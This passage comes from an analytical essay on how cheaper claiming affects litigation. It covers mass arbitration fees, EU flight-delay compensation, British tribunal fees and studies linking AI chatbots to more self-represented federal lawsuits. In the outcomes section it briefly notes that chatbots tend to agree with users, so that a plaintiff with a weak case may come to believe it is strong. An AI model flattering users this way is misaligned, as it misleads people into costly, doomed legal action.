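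Plaintiffs' lawyers then began to file thousands of individual arbitration demands against one company. Advertising and software made it cheap to sign up each additional claimant, much as in mass injury litigation, but in arbitration each one also added to the defendant's fees. Business Law Today's *The Evolution of Mass Arbitration* calculates that 1,000 demands under the American Arbitration Association's ordinary consumer rules would cost a business between $1,775,000 and $2,275,000 in filing and case-management fees. For 5,000 demands with telephone hearings, the Institute for Legal Reform's *Mass Arbitration Shakedown* (2023) estimates over $13 million, or more than $2,600 each. The institute is part of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, but it calculated the figure from a published fee schedule.

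Fees of that size affect settlements more than the merits do. If a customer has an even chance of winning $200 and the company must pay $2,000 in fees to contest her demand, it will settle for anything up to $2,100, and for up to $2,000 even if she has no chance of winning. Rosenberg and Shavell's nuisance suits pose the same problem, except that here the defendant wrote the rule that makes its defense so expensive.

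The food delivery company DoorDash received a bill for roughly $12 million when its couriers filed arbitration claims in bulk. It then tried to settle the claims through a class action, which its contract had ruled out. *Forced Arbitration in a Pandemic* (2021), a report critical of arbitration clauses, describes the attempt and quotes Judge William Alsup's reply: "This hypocrisy will not be blessed." DoorDash also required couriers to accept a new contract with a different arbitration provider, but the court held it to the original one, according to ACC Docket's *How to Avoid Mass Arbitration Claims*. Amazon removed both the arbitration clause and the class-action ban from its consumer terms in July 2021, after one law firm had served about 75,000 demands.

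The episode therefore changed companies' contracts, but it is much less clear whether it changed how they treated couriers or customers. A company that pays $2,000 to get rid of a demand learns that arbitration is expensive but not which of its practices broke the law, and few cases got far enough for an arbitrator to decide that. Even so, a valid $200 claim that nobody would have brought alone became a real threat. If the companies had allowed class actions, one proceeding could have dealt with most of these claims without thousands of separate fees.

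The American Arbitration Association changed its fees in January 2024. A mass filing now starts with a flat fee of $8,125 for the business and $3,125 for the claimants as a group, according to the Institute for Legal Reform's *Arbitration Fee Schedule Changes Impact Abusive Practice of Mass Arbitration*. For 5,000 demands, the business's opening fee works out to $1.63 per demand. The Lever's *It Just Got More Expensive To Fight Corporate Abuse* objects that claimants whose cases go forward must now also pay case-management fees that companies used to pay. The claimants' opening fee weighs most on the smallest mass filings, since it is 63 cents each for 5,000 people but more than $60 each for 50.

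Courts and companies also resisted mass arbitration. When tens of thousands of Illinois residents filed demands accusing Samsung of collecting their facial data without consent, the company refused to pay its share of the arbitration fees. A federal appeals court reversed an order that would have made it arbitrate and pay, according to *Mass Arbitration* (2025), a yearly survey of the case law. Some businesses have also sued the law firms behind such filings. Mondaq's *Mass Arbitration*, written for companies that face these claims, warns that generative AI lets firms write thousands of individualized demands. That would make the demands harder to challenge as copies of one another without making them more likely to be true.

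### Compensation for late flights

A passenger who arrives at least three hours late on a flight from a European Union airport can claim between €250 and €600 in cash, whatever the ticket price. The airline must pay unless it proves that exceptional circumstances caused the delay. The rule dates from 2004, but for years few passengers knew about it or wanted to argue with an airline over €250. Online agencies now pursue these claims for a share of the money and charge nothing if they fail.

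These claims suit automation because the law fixes the amount and flight records show how late the plane was, so the main dispute is usually about the cause. The agencies choose which claims to take and, because they are paid only for wins, have good reason to turn weak ones away. This helps to explain Flightright's marketing claim of a 99% success rate in court (*The EU Air Passenger Rights Regulation*). In a typical case, a local court near Munich's airport ordered the defendant to pay €250, interest and the whole cost of the lawsuit on a claim that the plaintiff had acquired by assignment (AG Erding, 2025).

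German courts received about 125,000 flight cases in 2023, 80% more than a year earlier, according to Pfeil's parliamentary question *Überlastung des Amtsgerichts Köln* (2024), which cites a count by the German judges' association. The local court in Cologne, where Lufthansa has its seat, received about 37,300 of them. The total rose to about 131,000 in 2024 (*Neues Onlineportal für Klagen von Fluggästen*, 2025) and fell to about 121,000 in 2025 (Particle News, *German Courts Strained by 121,000 Air Passenger Claims*). In Königs Wusterhausen, whose court covers Berlin's airport, flight cases made up about 93% of civil filings in 2025.

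Airlines let many of these claims go to court, where the loser pays both sides' costs, which is odd if most of the claims are good. An airline may dispute the cause of a delay. It may also gain by waiting to see who gives up. Suppose it owes €250 to each of 1,000 passengers, and each suit it loses costs another €200. If one passenger in ten would sue, refusing everyone costs €45,000, while paying everyone costs €250,000. Refusing remains cheaper until about 56% of passengers would sue. Cheaper claiming therefore leads to more suits up to that point, after which the airline does better to pay at once and the suits should disappear.

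Cologne's caseload fell from about 41,300 in 2024 to 22,491 in 2025. An airline may have begun to pay more readily, but some of the cases may have moved to Frankfurt, where the caseload rose in the same year. The German government has made claiming even cheaper. Its online service helps passengers prepare a claim themselves, and the Cologne bar association (Rechtsanwaltskammer Köln, 2026) describes a pilot of online proceedings for flight claims and other money claims of up to €10,000.

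Airlines are the only group of defendants here whose behavior researchers have measured well. The rule covers a flight into the European Union from outside if a European airline operates it, but not if a foreign airline does. *Consumer Rights Improve Service Quality* (Gnutzmann and Śpiewanowski, 2018) uses this difference to compare European and foreign airlines on 15 of the busiest such routes, along with routes outside the rule, over eight months in 2016 and 2017. The comparison controls for differences between airlines and for conditions on each route at each time.

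On international routes, where the average delay was about 10 minutes, the rule shortened the average departure delay by 4.9 minutes and the average arrival delay by 3.9. The effect ranged from 2.5 minutes on the most competitive routes to 7.8 on the least competitive, where passengers could not easily switch airlines. Because departures as well as arrivals became more punctual, airlines had not merely padded their timetables. The published version, *Can consumer rights improve on-time performance?* (Gnutzmann and Śpiewanowski, 2023), reaches the same result and finds the largest gains among traditional airlines.

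A rough calculation shows how this could make a very small claim worthwhile. Gnutzmann and Śpiewanowski cite an estimate that the rule costs airlines a little over 0.6% of revenue, or about €1.20 on a €200 ticket. Saving each passenger an average of 3.9 minutes is worth about €1.20 if travelers value their time at about €18 an hour. Most of the €1.20 goes to passengers as compensation, so paying it costs society less than that. The calculation leaves out what airlines spend to become more punctual and what the courts spend on the suits.

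The study also measures the effect of the whole rule and doesn't separate out the agencies' contribution. Gnutzmann and Śpiewanowski argue, plausibly, that the agencies raised the share of passengers who claim and made the threat to sue credible, but they don't compare delays before and after the agencies arrived. Their later work for an association of passenger-rights advocates found that flights under the rule were up to 70% less likely than flights in the United States to be over three hours late, according to SkyRefund's *EU261 cut flight delays by 70 percent*. That comparison is weaker, since American and European airlines fly in different weather and different air traffic systems.

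The airlines' trade body, IATA, replies that European delays have risen since 2004 and follow traffic and air traffic control capacity. But delays may rise everywhere as traffic grows and still rise less for airlines that have to pay for them. IATA makes a better point about side effects. An airline that can't find a spare plane within three hours may cancel the flight, although most passengers would rather arrive late than not travel. Regional airlines also say they have dropped routes. Tus Airways paid €950,000 in compensation in 2018 on turnover of €18 million, and the following year it cancelled every route with a high risk of delay, according to ERA, an association of regional airlines. Such cuts reduce delays without making the remaining flights more punctual.

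### Fees in British employment tribunals

Employment tribunals hear most British workers' claims for unpaid wages, unfair dismissal and discrimination. They were free to use until July 29, 2013. The government then charged £390 in total to take a simple claim, such as one for unpaid wages, to a hearing, and £1,200 for a more complex one, such as one for unfair dismissal. It wanted users to bear more of the cost and hoped the fees would discourage weak claims. A tribunal could order a losing employer to refund the fee, but otherwise each side normally paid its own costs.

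Legal Action Group's *Workers priced out of justice* (2017) gives the exact counts for the year before and the year after the change. The table adds figures from the Ministry of Justice's *Review of the introduction of fees in the Employment Tribunals* and later reports. The table counts only claims by one person, because a few group claims against large employers can move the total by tens of thousands.

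| Period | Fee to reach a hearing | Single claims |
|---|---|---|
| Year to June 2013 | None | 53,844 |
| Year to September 2014 | £390 or £1,200 | 18,480 |
| Year to September 2015 | £390 or £1,200 | about 17,000 |
| April to June 2018, at a yearly rate | None | about 44,000 |
| Year to March 2026 | None | 50,000 |

The government had assumed that each £100 of fee would remove between 1% and 5% of claims, so a £390 fee should have removed at most a fifth. Complaints subject to that fee fell by 69% in the first year. Those subject to the £1,200 fee fell by less, 61%, because more money was usually at stake. The ministry thought the improving economy would have reduced single claims by about 8% anyway, which suggests that the fees caused most of the fall.

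After the Supreme Court struck down the fees on July 26, 2017, claims rose almost as abruptly as they had fallen. Claims over deductions from wages went from 549 that July to 2,926 in August, according to Irwin Mitchell's *Huge increase in employment tribunal claims since fees abolished* (2017). Single claims had been steady at about 4,300 a quarter, and New Law Journal's *Claims have risen since fees ended* (2018) reports 10,996 in the second quarter of 2018. That was about four-fifths of the level before fees.

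The remaining claimants did not do better after the fees, as they should have if the fees had mainly removed weak claims. The Law Gazette reports that 11% of claims succeeded at a hearing and 7% failed there in 2012/13, compared with 6% and 6% in the last quarter of 2015. HR Magazine calculates the shares differently and finds that unsuccessful claims rose from just under 20% to nearly 30%. The ministry's review found "little change" in the outcomes of cases that reached a hearing, and the government accepted in court that it had no basis for saying that only stronger cases remained.

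Hearing results alone can't show whether the fees improved the quality of claims, because the fees may also have changed which claims reached a hearing, the problem that Priest and Klein described. Some employers reportedly put off negotiating to see whether the worker would pay the fee. The share of claims that settled through Acas, the state conciliation service, fell from 33% to 8% in 2014/15 before recovering to 31%. Still, the fall in success is some evidence against a large improvement in quality.

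The evidence on the size of claims is clearer. Before the fees, 34% of successful race discrimination claims led to awards under £3,000. By 2015/16, 8% did, and the median award had risen from £4,831 to £13,760. Tribunal judges reported the largest falls in claims for unpaid wages and holiday pay, and in claims that sought no money.

A fee works this way because it takes the same amount from a good small claim as from a poor one. Suppose a worker is 90% sure of winning £900 in unpaid wages, the median award for such claims in 2013. Only about half of winners were paid in full, even after enforcement action, so assume she has a 50% chance of being paid if she wins. Her claim is worth £405 without fees. With a £390 fee, which the employer should refund if she wins but may not, it is worth about £190, and pursuing it also takes working time. A colleague with a 10% chance of winning £40,000 for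 discrimination, and the same chance of being paid, has a claim worth £2,000 without fees and £860 after a £1,200 fee. The fees are therefore more likely to deter the first worker, although she has the better case.

Acas surveyed workers who had failed to reach a settlement and then did not claim, and the reason they gave most often was fees. More than two-thirds of those who cited fees said they couldn't afford them, and some of the others said the fee was as much as they were owed.

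Before introducing the fees, the government produced an economic analysis that treated the free tribunals as wasteful because workers used them more than they would if they paid the full cost. That conclusion depended on the assumption that claims benefit only the people involved. In Shavell's terms, the government counted *k*, the court's cost, and set *D* to zero.

In *R (on the application of UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017), a trade union's challenge to employment tribunal fees, Lord Reed rejected the assumption that tribunals benefit only the people who use them. He argued that employers respect workers' rights partly because they know workers can claim, and that negotiation works only if both sides know a tribunal will decide the matter if talks fail. Precedents also benefit other people, and he noted that the government's own written case cited more than 60 earlier cases. The UK Supreme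 Court held the fees unlawful because they obstructed the right of access to justice, so it did not need to estimate how much deterrence the lost claims would have provided.

Nobody measured at the time whether employers withheld more wages while claiming was expensive. The ministry's review counted claims, settlements and fee income. The threat of a claim may not have deterred employers much to begin with, since 35% of successful claimants received nothing even after they tried to enforce their awards. The saving to taxpayers was also modest. After waivers for people on low incomes, fees covered 13% of the tribunals' costs instead of the third the government had expected, because so many people stopped claiming.

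Workers now face long waits instead of fees. In the year to March 2026 the tribunals received 50,000 single claims and closed 26,000, according to Workplace Journal's *Employment tribunal caseload hits record high in 2025/26* (2026). At that pace, the 64,000 still open would take about two and a half years to close. The Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) shows that from April to June single claims were 28% higher than a year earlier and the number closed was 6% lower.

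### Who could answer, and who could change

The four groups of defendants had very different means of defending themselves.

| Episode | Defendants | Cost of answering a claim | Effect on conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt collection | Individuals, mostly without lawyers | High for them, so most never answer | Little reason to expect much |
| Mass arbitration | Large companies | About $2,000 in fees under the old prices | New contracts, with little evidence on pay or privacy |
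| Flight claims | Airlines | Low, but the loser pays both sides | Shorter delays and some dropped routes |
| Tribunal claims | Employers | Their own legal costs, seldom recoverable | Unmeasured |

The benefits of cheaper claims were clearest where the defendant could reduce the harm and whoever brought a bad claim lost money. An airline can keep a spare plane ready to reduce delays, and a claims agency loses its fee if it sues over a flight that landed on time. By contrast, a debt collector often earns as much from a bad claim as from a good one, and in mass arbitration a bad demand cost the company nearly as much as a good one.

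Someone who sues her landlord or employer with a chatbot has most in common with the British tribunal claimants. She is an individual facing a better-funded opponent over a modest sum, and a cost that had little to do with the strength of her case kept her from suing before. The British evidence suggests that removing such a barrier can more than double the number of claims, and that many of the new ones will be small but not especially weak. But a fee is only an obstacle, whereas a chatbot also influences what people believe they are owed and can suggest claims that a worker in 2018 would have had to think of herself.

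Flight claims are a less reliable precedent for the tenant's suit over her deposit. The law rarely fixes the amount she is owed, public records don't show why a landlord kept a deposit, and no agency would reject a hopeless claim. And in most American cases she won't owe the landlord's legal costs if she loses. A firm that used AI to sign up thousands of tenants could screen out bad claims, provided that it earned nothing from them. If each filing imposed a fixed cost on the landlord, the result would look more like mass arbitration.

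Debt collection shows what businesses can do with the same tools. Georgetown Law argues that bulk filing by corporations is a greater danger to the courts than people without lawyers, and the fact that debt collectors more than doubled their filings without generative AI supports the concern. Cheaper drafting also gives defendants a way to answer, which they mostly lacked before. In the example with the $150 suit, if the default rate fell from 70% to 40% because more people raised a good defense, each suit would be worth $90 to the collector instead of $270. Below 25%, the collector would lose money on the whole batch.

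Pew Charitable Trusts describes a randomized trial in Boston in which people sued over debts took part in their cases twice as often when they received extra mailings. The mailings could only help the people they reached, and a chatbot can't help someone whose court papers went to an old address.

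## Filings and outcomes since AI chatbots

The UK Supreme Court struck down tribunal fees on a single day, so the jump in claims that followed had an obvious cause. The effect of chatbots is harder to isolate. ChatGPT was released to the public on November 30, 2022, but people took it up over several years, and courts don't record whether a plaintiff used a chatbot. Researchers therefore look for chatbots' effects in the number of lawsuits, who files them and how complaints are worded. Most of their data come from American federal courts, which keep detailed records but hear less than a tenth of the country's civil cases.

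### More plaintiffs without lawyers

Shah and Levy used records of more than 4.5 million federal civil cases filed since fiscal year 2005, leaving out prisoners' petitions and mass litigation. Federal fiscal years end on September 30, so ChatGPT was available for most of fiscal 2023.

| Fiscal year | Self-represented cases | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2022, yearly average | 23,210 | about 11% |
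| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% |

Plaintiffs account for nearly all of the increase in self-represented cases. Cases in which only the plaintiff lacked a lawyer rose from an average of 19,705 a year between 2015 and 2022 to 39,167 in 2025, while cases in which only the defendant lacked one fell from 4,650 to 3,896. In all but six states, people filed more self-represented cases in 2025 than in any year from 2005 to 2022, so a local cause, such as one court's more lenient rules, can't explain the rise.

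Shah and Levy expected AI to matter most in cases where writing the complaint is most of the work. They divided 86 types of case into two groups by how often people represented themselves before 2022. The self-represented share rose sharply in the group where self-representation was already common, which includes civil rights, foreclosure and job discrimination. It barely changed in the other group, which includes patents and product liability.

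But if AI raised self-representation by the same proportion everywhere, the share of plaintiffs without lawyers would also rise by more percentage points where it started higher. Zhang and colleagues' figures on that share can be used to compare both percentage-point and proportional increases.

| Type of case | 2010–2022 | 2025 | Change in points | Change in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil rights | 26.1% | 38.5% | +12.4 | +48% |
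| Other federal statutes | 11.2% | 21.5% | +10.3 | +92% |
| Contract | 4.2% | 6.7% | +2.5 | +60% |
| Labor | 2.9% | 4.4% | +1.5 | +52% |
| Torts | 7.9% | 10.3% | +2.4 | +30% |
| Intellectual property | 2.9% | 3.4% | +0.5 | +17% |
| Social Security appeals | 6.4% | 4.0% | −2.4 | −38% |

Self-representation grew proportionally more in contract and labor cases than in civil rights cases, so the split between simple and complex cases is less clear than it looks. The exceptions at the bottom of the table still fit the theory. Someone suing over a patent needs technical knowledge as well as a complaint, and in Social Security appeals representatives work for capped fees, so people have less reason to represent themselves. Zhang and colleagues also found no increase in California's small-claims courts, where the plaintiff fills in a one-page form and lawyers may not appear. Civil rights cases account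 for roughly 10,000 of the additional self-represented suits a year, more than half the total.

Whether lawyers appear to have lost work to chatbots depends on the year the comparison starts. The first two rows below use Zhang and colleagues' figures for 89 of the 94 federal districts, and the last row uses Shah and Levy's.

| Starting point | Self-represented cases by 2025 | Represented cases by 2025 |
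|---|---|---|
| 2022 | +19,143 (86%) | +35,924 (21%) |
| 2019 | about +15,800 (62%) | about −6,300 (−3%) |
| Average of 2005–2022 | +18,280 (79%) | about +12,900 (7%) |

Shah and Levy attribute 59% of the growth in federal civil filings to people without lawyers, measured from the long-run average. Measured from 2022, the share is 35%. Measured from 2019, it is more than 100%, because filings by lawyers fell. The increase in self-represented cases is large from every starting point, but the change in represented cases depends too much on the starting point to prove much. If lawyers would otherwise have filed as many cases in 2025 as in 2019, at most 6,300 of the 15,800 additional self-represented cases came from people who would have used a lawyer, and at least 9,500 were new suits.

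### Prisoners as a comparison group

Shah and Levy do not claim to prove that AI caused the increase. Everyone got access to chatbots at the same time, so they had no group without access to compare against and relied on the share's stability over almost two decades. *The New Pro Se* finds the same break in about 2.8 million filings. The share of plaintiffs without lawyers grew by less than a tenth of a percentage point a year before ChatGPT and by three percentage points a year afterwards. There was no clear jump at the release itself, as one would expect if people adopted chatbots gradually.

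Zhang and colleagues used prisoners as a comparison group because chatbots had hardly reached them. Prisoners file tens of thousands of federal petitions a year, about nine in ten of them without a lawyer. Within each district, the researchers compared the self-represented share of prisoner petitions with the share in other civil cases. This comparison cancels out anything that affects both groups in a district, such as a change in how clerks record cases.

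The share of non-prisoner litigants without lawyers rose relative to the share among prisoners by 0.3 percentage points in 2023, 1.5 in 2024 and 6.6 in 2025, all measured from 2022. The two shares had already been converging slowly, and adjusting for that lowers the 2025 estimate to 5.7 points. When the researchers repeated the comparison as if the change had come in various earlier years, they found three-year shifts of between −1.7 and +2.4 points, compared with +4.6 for 2023 to 2025.

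The estimate of 6.6 points is larger than the actual rise among other litigants, which was 5.2 points. The other 1.4 points come from a fall in the prisoners' share, which has no obvious connection to AI. The prisoners' share, at 90%, also has little room to grow, so it might not rise much even if there was a nationwide shift toward self-representation. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared odds, the chance of having no lawyer divided by the chance of having one. Relative to prisoners, the odds had hardly moved in 2024 but were about 70% higher by 2025, so on this measure nearly all of the effect appears in 2025.

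The larger weakness of comparing prisoners with everyone else is that it can't rule out causes that affect only people outside prison, such as losing a job or falling behind on a car loan. Two of the objections from Georgetown Law involve such causes.

### Economic distress and federal enforcement

Georgetown Law points out that filings began to rise in 2021, before ChatGPT, while American households were running into financial trouble. Household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025. Georgetown Law argues that people who fall behind on debts get sued and can't afford lawyers.

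That mechanism would produce more defendants without lawyers, but their number fell. A better version of the argument is that people short of money have more reason to sue and less ability to pay a lawyer. A larger share of self-represented plaintiffs should then qualify to file without prepaying the court fee. According to *The New Pro Se*, the share with such a waiver fell from 42.3% before ChatGPT to 35.9% after it. Applied to the paper's filing counts, those shares imply that filings with a waiver grew by about 31% and filings without one by about 72%, so roughly three-quarters of the additional suits came from people without a waiver. A person in financial difficulty may still be able to pay the $405 fee, but severe poverty does not explain most of the increase.

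Georgetown Law also says that the self-represented share rose from 10% to 14% between 2008 and 2012, which would show that a recession can produce a similar jump. But in Zhang and colleagues' series, the share stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% every year from 2005 to 2022, and earlier research cited by Shah and Levy found a steady rate of about 11% through the recession. Self-represented filings increased from 2021, but lawyers' filings also recovered from the pandemic, and the self-represented share was no higher in fiscal 2023 than before.

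The argument about federal enforcement is stronger. In 2025 the Trump administration cut back the agencies that sue on behalf of ordinary people. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dismissed or rolled back 42 enforcement actions by October, and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division lost 70% of its lawyers. Georgetown Law argues that companies behave worse as a result and victims have to sue for themselves. It cites a court attorney in Minnesota who saw filings by non-prisoners rise by half starting around March 2025.

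The retreat of enforcement could explain part of the jump in filings in fiscal 2025, though not the rise before it. More than half of the increase over the long-run average came in fiscal 2025, and civil rights and consumer cases grew fastest, both of which fit this explanation. But people without lawyers had already filed 36% more cases than the long-run average in fiscal 2024, which ended before the administration took office.

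Government policy certainly added some cases. In Zhang and colleagues' records, self-represented immigration cases rose by roughly 2,200 a year, and petitions from people held during the 2025 enforcement surge make up most of that category. Shah and Levy found a similar distortion in Vermont, where a group of immigration litigants chose to file, but excluding Vermont did not change their results.

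### Courts outside the United States

American politics can't explain the increase in self-represented cases in Australia. The Federal Court there assigned judges 861 proceedings brought by self-represented people in the year to June 2026, up 80% from 477 the year before, according to EconoTimes' *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (2026). The court usually makes the loser pay the winner's costs, which should discourage doubtful claims, though a plaintiff with few assets may not worry much about such an order.

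The court's figures do not link the increase to AI, and a single year's change in a court with so few of these cases could have other causes, such as a new kind of immigration dispute. The 28% rise in single claims at British employment tribunals in the spring of 2026 may also reflect AI use, but it is likewise unexplained. Neither set of figures records whether the claimant used a chatbot.

### Signs of AI in complaints

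If AI is behind the increase, the complaints should show signs of it. Shah and Levy drew 200 federal complaints at random from each year between 2019 and 2026 and tested them with Pangram, a commercial AI-detection program. They counted a complaint as showing AI use if Pangram gave any probability above zero. By that measure, AI appeared in one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, and in 1% of those from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18% from early 2026. Because each year's sample is only 200 complaints, the true share for early 2026 could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 24%.

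The 18% figure comes from a sample of all complaints, though Georgetown Law describes it as a sample of self-represented filings. The archive behind the sample depends on people who use one browser extension, mostly lawyers, journalists and researchers, so it underrepresents complaints from people without lawyers. The figure therefore shows that AI is being used in federal complaints generally, but not how many of the additional self-represented suits came from people using AI.

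Georgetown Law is right that AI detectors are unreliable. It warns that they wrongly flag writing by non-native English speakers, and that the accuracy study Shah and Levy cite did not test Pangram on legal text. Shah and Levy did run Pangram on 800 older complaints, however, and it wrongly flagged one. The other errors Georgetown Law describes are misses, in which a detector fails to flag machine-written text. In one study, paraphrasing a machine-written text cut the detection rate from 70.3% to 4.6%. Misses make the true share higher than 18%.

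Stanford researchers had more trouble with AI detectors when they studied complaints from four state courts. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, published in November 2026, reports that one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings. Legal writing has a narrow vocabulary and many stock phrases, which give a detector less evidence for telling AI text from human text.

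To choose the right setting, they needed complaints that certainly involved AI. They used Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions about invented citations, since only AI was likely to have made those mistakes, and added a set of comparison filings. They then estimated the share of new complaints that were more similar to the filings with invented citations than to filings from before ChatGPT. In Santa Clara, that share rose from almost nothing in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports a similar share for San Francisco. The figures for both counties exclude debt collection.

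Filings with fake citations probably come from careless users, so a method calibrated on them may miss filings by people who edit what the chatbot writes. Stanford HAI calls its estimates conservative.

Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026) reports that 72% of Santa Clara complaints from people without lawyers had signs of AI in 2026, up from 19% in 2024. About a third of lawyers' complaints had such signs. If the overall share was 38%, lawyers filed about 88 of every 100 complaints. About 29 of those would have signs of AI, compared with about nine of the 12 from people without lawyers. So most of the complaints with signs of AI probably came from lawyers, even though people without lawyers were much more likely to use AI.

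*The New Pro Se* used a simpler test on 12,842 federal complaints filed by people without lawyers in civil rights or other statutory cases. It scored each complaint on how uniform its sentences were, how varied its vocabulary was and how often it used words typical of AI. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also scored highly, so the study counted only the increase in the share of complaints with high scores above that earlier level. The increase was 13.9 percentage points among complaints written freely and 9.8 points when complaints on standard court forms were included.

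These figures give a rough lower limit on AI's contribution to the increase in filings. After ChatGPT's release, plaintiffs without lawyers filed about 6,420 federal cases a quarter, 2,270 more than before. If 9.8% of them had detectable signs of AI, that is about 630 cases, or a little over a quarter of the increase. The count leaves out people who asked a chatbot what to claim and then wrote the complaint themselves, and Santa Clara's 72% suggests that it misses a lot of AI use.

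Fake citations are evidence of AI use that doesn't depend on detection software. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks 2026) reports that courts worldwide have issued more than 2,000 decisions about material that AI invented, most of them involving people without lawyers. These decisions undercount AI use because they don't include AI-written complaints with genuine citations.

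AI is probably the largest single cause of the rise in self-represented federal suits. The rise began before the change of government, it is small in cases where drafting is not the obstacle to suing, and the wording of complaints changed over the same years. The evidence does not show whether AI accounts for half of the rise or nearly all of it.

### More activity in each case

Defense lawyers say that plaintiffs who use AI file more and fight harder. Shah and Levy tested this by counting docket entries, the items in a court's log of a case, such as motions, responses, orders and hearing dates. They counted the entries from each case's first 180 days. They had full logs for 54 of the 94 federal districts, and those 54 handle about 80% of the relevant cases.

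Before AI, self-represented cases averaged 16.9 entries in that time. By the second quarter of 2025, the average had risen 38% to 23.3. The number of these cases per court had also nearly doubled, so their total entries were 158% higher. Almost all of the growth per case came from the simple types, where the average rose from 16.4 to 24.3. In the complex types, it rose from 19.0 to 19.2.

Cases with lawyers on both sides also became busier, with docket entries rising from 18.2 to 22.5. Lawyers use AI too, so this could be the start of the arms race that Curl and colleagues predicted. It also means that people without lawyers don't account for all of the 38% increase. If the same pressures raised activity in every case by 23%, self-represented cases grew only about 12% busier beyond that. That is close to the Denver defense lawyer's estimate that such cases cost 10% to 15% more, although docket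 entries are a crude measure of cost because a one-line scheduling order counts as much as a 40-page motion.

Shah and Levy find no sign yet that the extra activity has slowed the courts. The share of self-represented cases that end within 180 days is about the same as between 2015 and 2019. Courts received almost twice as many of these cases, so they closed about twice as many in that time. Judges may be working longer hours, giving each case less attention or leaving other cases waiting, but Shah and Levy can't determine which from their data.

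### Dismissals, settlements and trials

If AI drafting mainly brought in weak claims, people without lawyers should now lose more often. Shah and Levy compared how their cases ended before and after AI chatbots arrived. Recent cases appear in the data as finished only if they ended quickly, so Shah and Levy counted only cases that ended within 180 days and were filed at least 180 days before the data ended.

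| How the case ended | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| The judge dismissed it | about 60% | 63% |
| The two sides settled | about 20% | 23% |
| The self-represented side lost a judgment | 19% | 13% |
| The self-represented side won a judgment | under 1% | under 1% |

Georgetown Law takes the fall in losses and the rise in settlements as a sign that people without lawyers may be doing better. But a dismissal is usually a defeat too, and dismissals and losses together fell only from 79% to 76%, which is weak evidence either way. These plaintiffs were also doing so badly before AI that weaker claims could not have lowered their results much.

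*The New Pro Se* appears to contradict this stability. Among free-form complaints filed after ChatGPT's release, judges dismissed 61.1% of those with signs of AI drafting and 53.6% of the others. Cases with flagged complaints were also more likely to end before the defendant answered, at 47.8% compared with 39.0%. The flagged complaints fared worse despite containing more legal citations, about 6.0 per 1,000 words compared with 4.4.

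Shah and Levy compare all self-represented cases before AI with all of them after it, whereas *The New Pro Se* compares flagged complaints with others from the same years. Flagged complaints made up about 18% of the finished cases in that study, so their 7.5-point higher dismissal rate raises the overall rate by only 1.3 points. That change would be too small to see in Shah and Levy's figures.

Timing may also explain some of the gap. *The New Pro Se* includes every case that had ended, however long ago it was filed, and flagged complaints are more recent on average because AI use was growing. Suppose half of all cases end within six months, and judges dismiss 70% of those but only 40% of the rest. The dismissal rate is 55% once every case has ended, but 70% among the newest cases, because only the quick ones have ended. If all the unflagged complaints were old and half of the flagged ones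 were new, the measured dismissal rates would be 55% for unflagged complaints and 60% for flagged ones, even if the complaints were equally good. *The New Pro Se* acknowledges that pending cases could distort its results.

If a real gap remains, it could have several causes, which the study can't separate. A federal complaint must allege plausible facts to survive a motion to dismiss, and chatbots are better at adding citations than at finding out what happened. People may also file claims they would once have dropped. And chatbots tend to agree with their users, so a plaintiff with a weak case may come to believe it is strong.

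Among complaints flagged as AI-drafted, 79.4% came from someone whose name had not appeared in the sample before, compared with 70.2% of the others. Serial litigants therefore did not file most of the AI-drafted complaints. The sample starts in 2018, so people who filed later had more time to build up earlier filings in it. Flagged complaints are mostly recent, which should have lowered their share of first-time filers, so the true difference may be larger. But a first-time filer in the sample is not necessarily new to litigation. Someone who used to sue through a lawyer would also appear as new, because the sample contains only complaints by people without one.

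The clearest change in settlements is their number. Among cases that ended within 180 days, self-represented litigants settled about 390 a quarter before AI chatbots and more than 900 by the second quarter of 2025. Defendants are evidently paying or conceding something in many more of these cases. The records don't include settlement amounts, so a landlord returning a full deposit looks the same as a company paying $500 to avoid a $5,000 defense.

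The number of federal trials has kept falling, but it is too early to expect AI to have affected it. There are also too few court judgments to compare. In *The New Pro Se*, plaintiffs won about three of 47 judgments on flagged complaints and 28 of 333 on the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Plaintiffs who used AI in these studies had only the chatbots of 2023 to 2025, which made more mistakes than current ones.

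### Why outcomes do not measure social value

If the new suits end the same way as the old ones, they are probably about as strong, but they may still not be worth their cost. Suppose each additional suit costs the defendant $5,000 and the court $1,000. The 18,280 additional suits in 2025 would then cost defendants and courts about $110 million, however many plaintiffs won or settled. In Shavell's model, the suits are worthwhile only if the threat of them prevents more than $6,000 of harm per suit, after subtracting the cost of precautions and the plaintiff's effort.

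Court records can't show whether lawsuits change how defendants behave. If 1,000 workers sue their employers for discrimination and 230 of them settle, the employers might change how they promote people, or they might treat the settlements as a cost of doing business and change nothing. The records of these suits would be the same either way. If the employers did change, later records would contain fewer suits, which could look like a failure of access to justice.

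Dismissals are just as ambiguous. Judges dismissed 61.1% of flagged complaints, but 45.3 percentage points of that are coded "other dismissal," a leftover category that covers many reasons. A worker whose employer did discriminate may lose because she left out a date or sued in the wrong court. Her suit might still make the employer more careful, whereas a baseless complaint with the same code would not.

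The timing of a dismissal is better evidence of who paid for the suit. When a judge screens out a complaint before the defendant must respond, the defendant spends almost nothing and the court bears nearly the whole cost. If the defendant's lawyer has to write a motion first, both pay. *The New Pro Se* records only that the case ended before the defendant answered, which could happen either way.

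Shah and Levy believe that the categories with the largest increases consist disproportionately of suits against the federal government, and they list civil rights, immigration and benefits appeals. Zhang and colleagues' figures support only part of that list, since people represented themselves less often in Social Security appeals in 2025 than before. When the defendant is a government agency, taxpayers usually pay its legal costs and any award, so the threat of a suit may influence officials less than it would a business owner who pays these costs herself.

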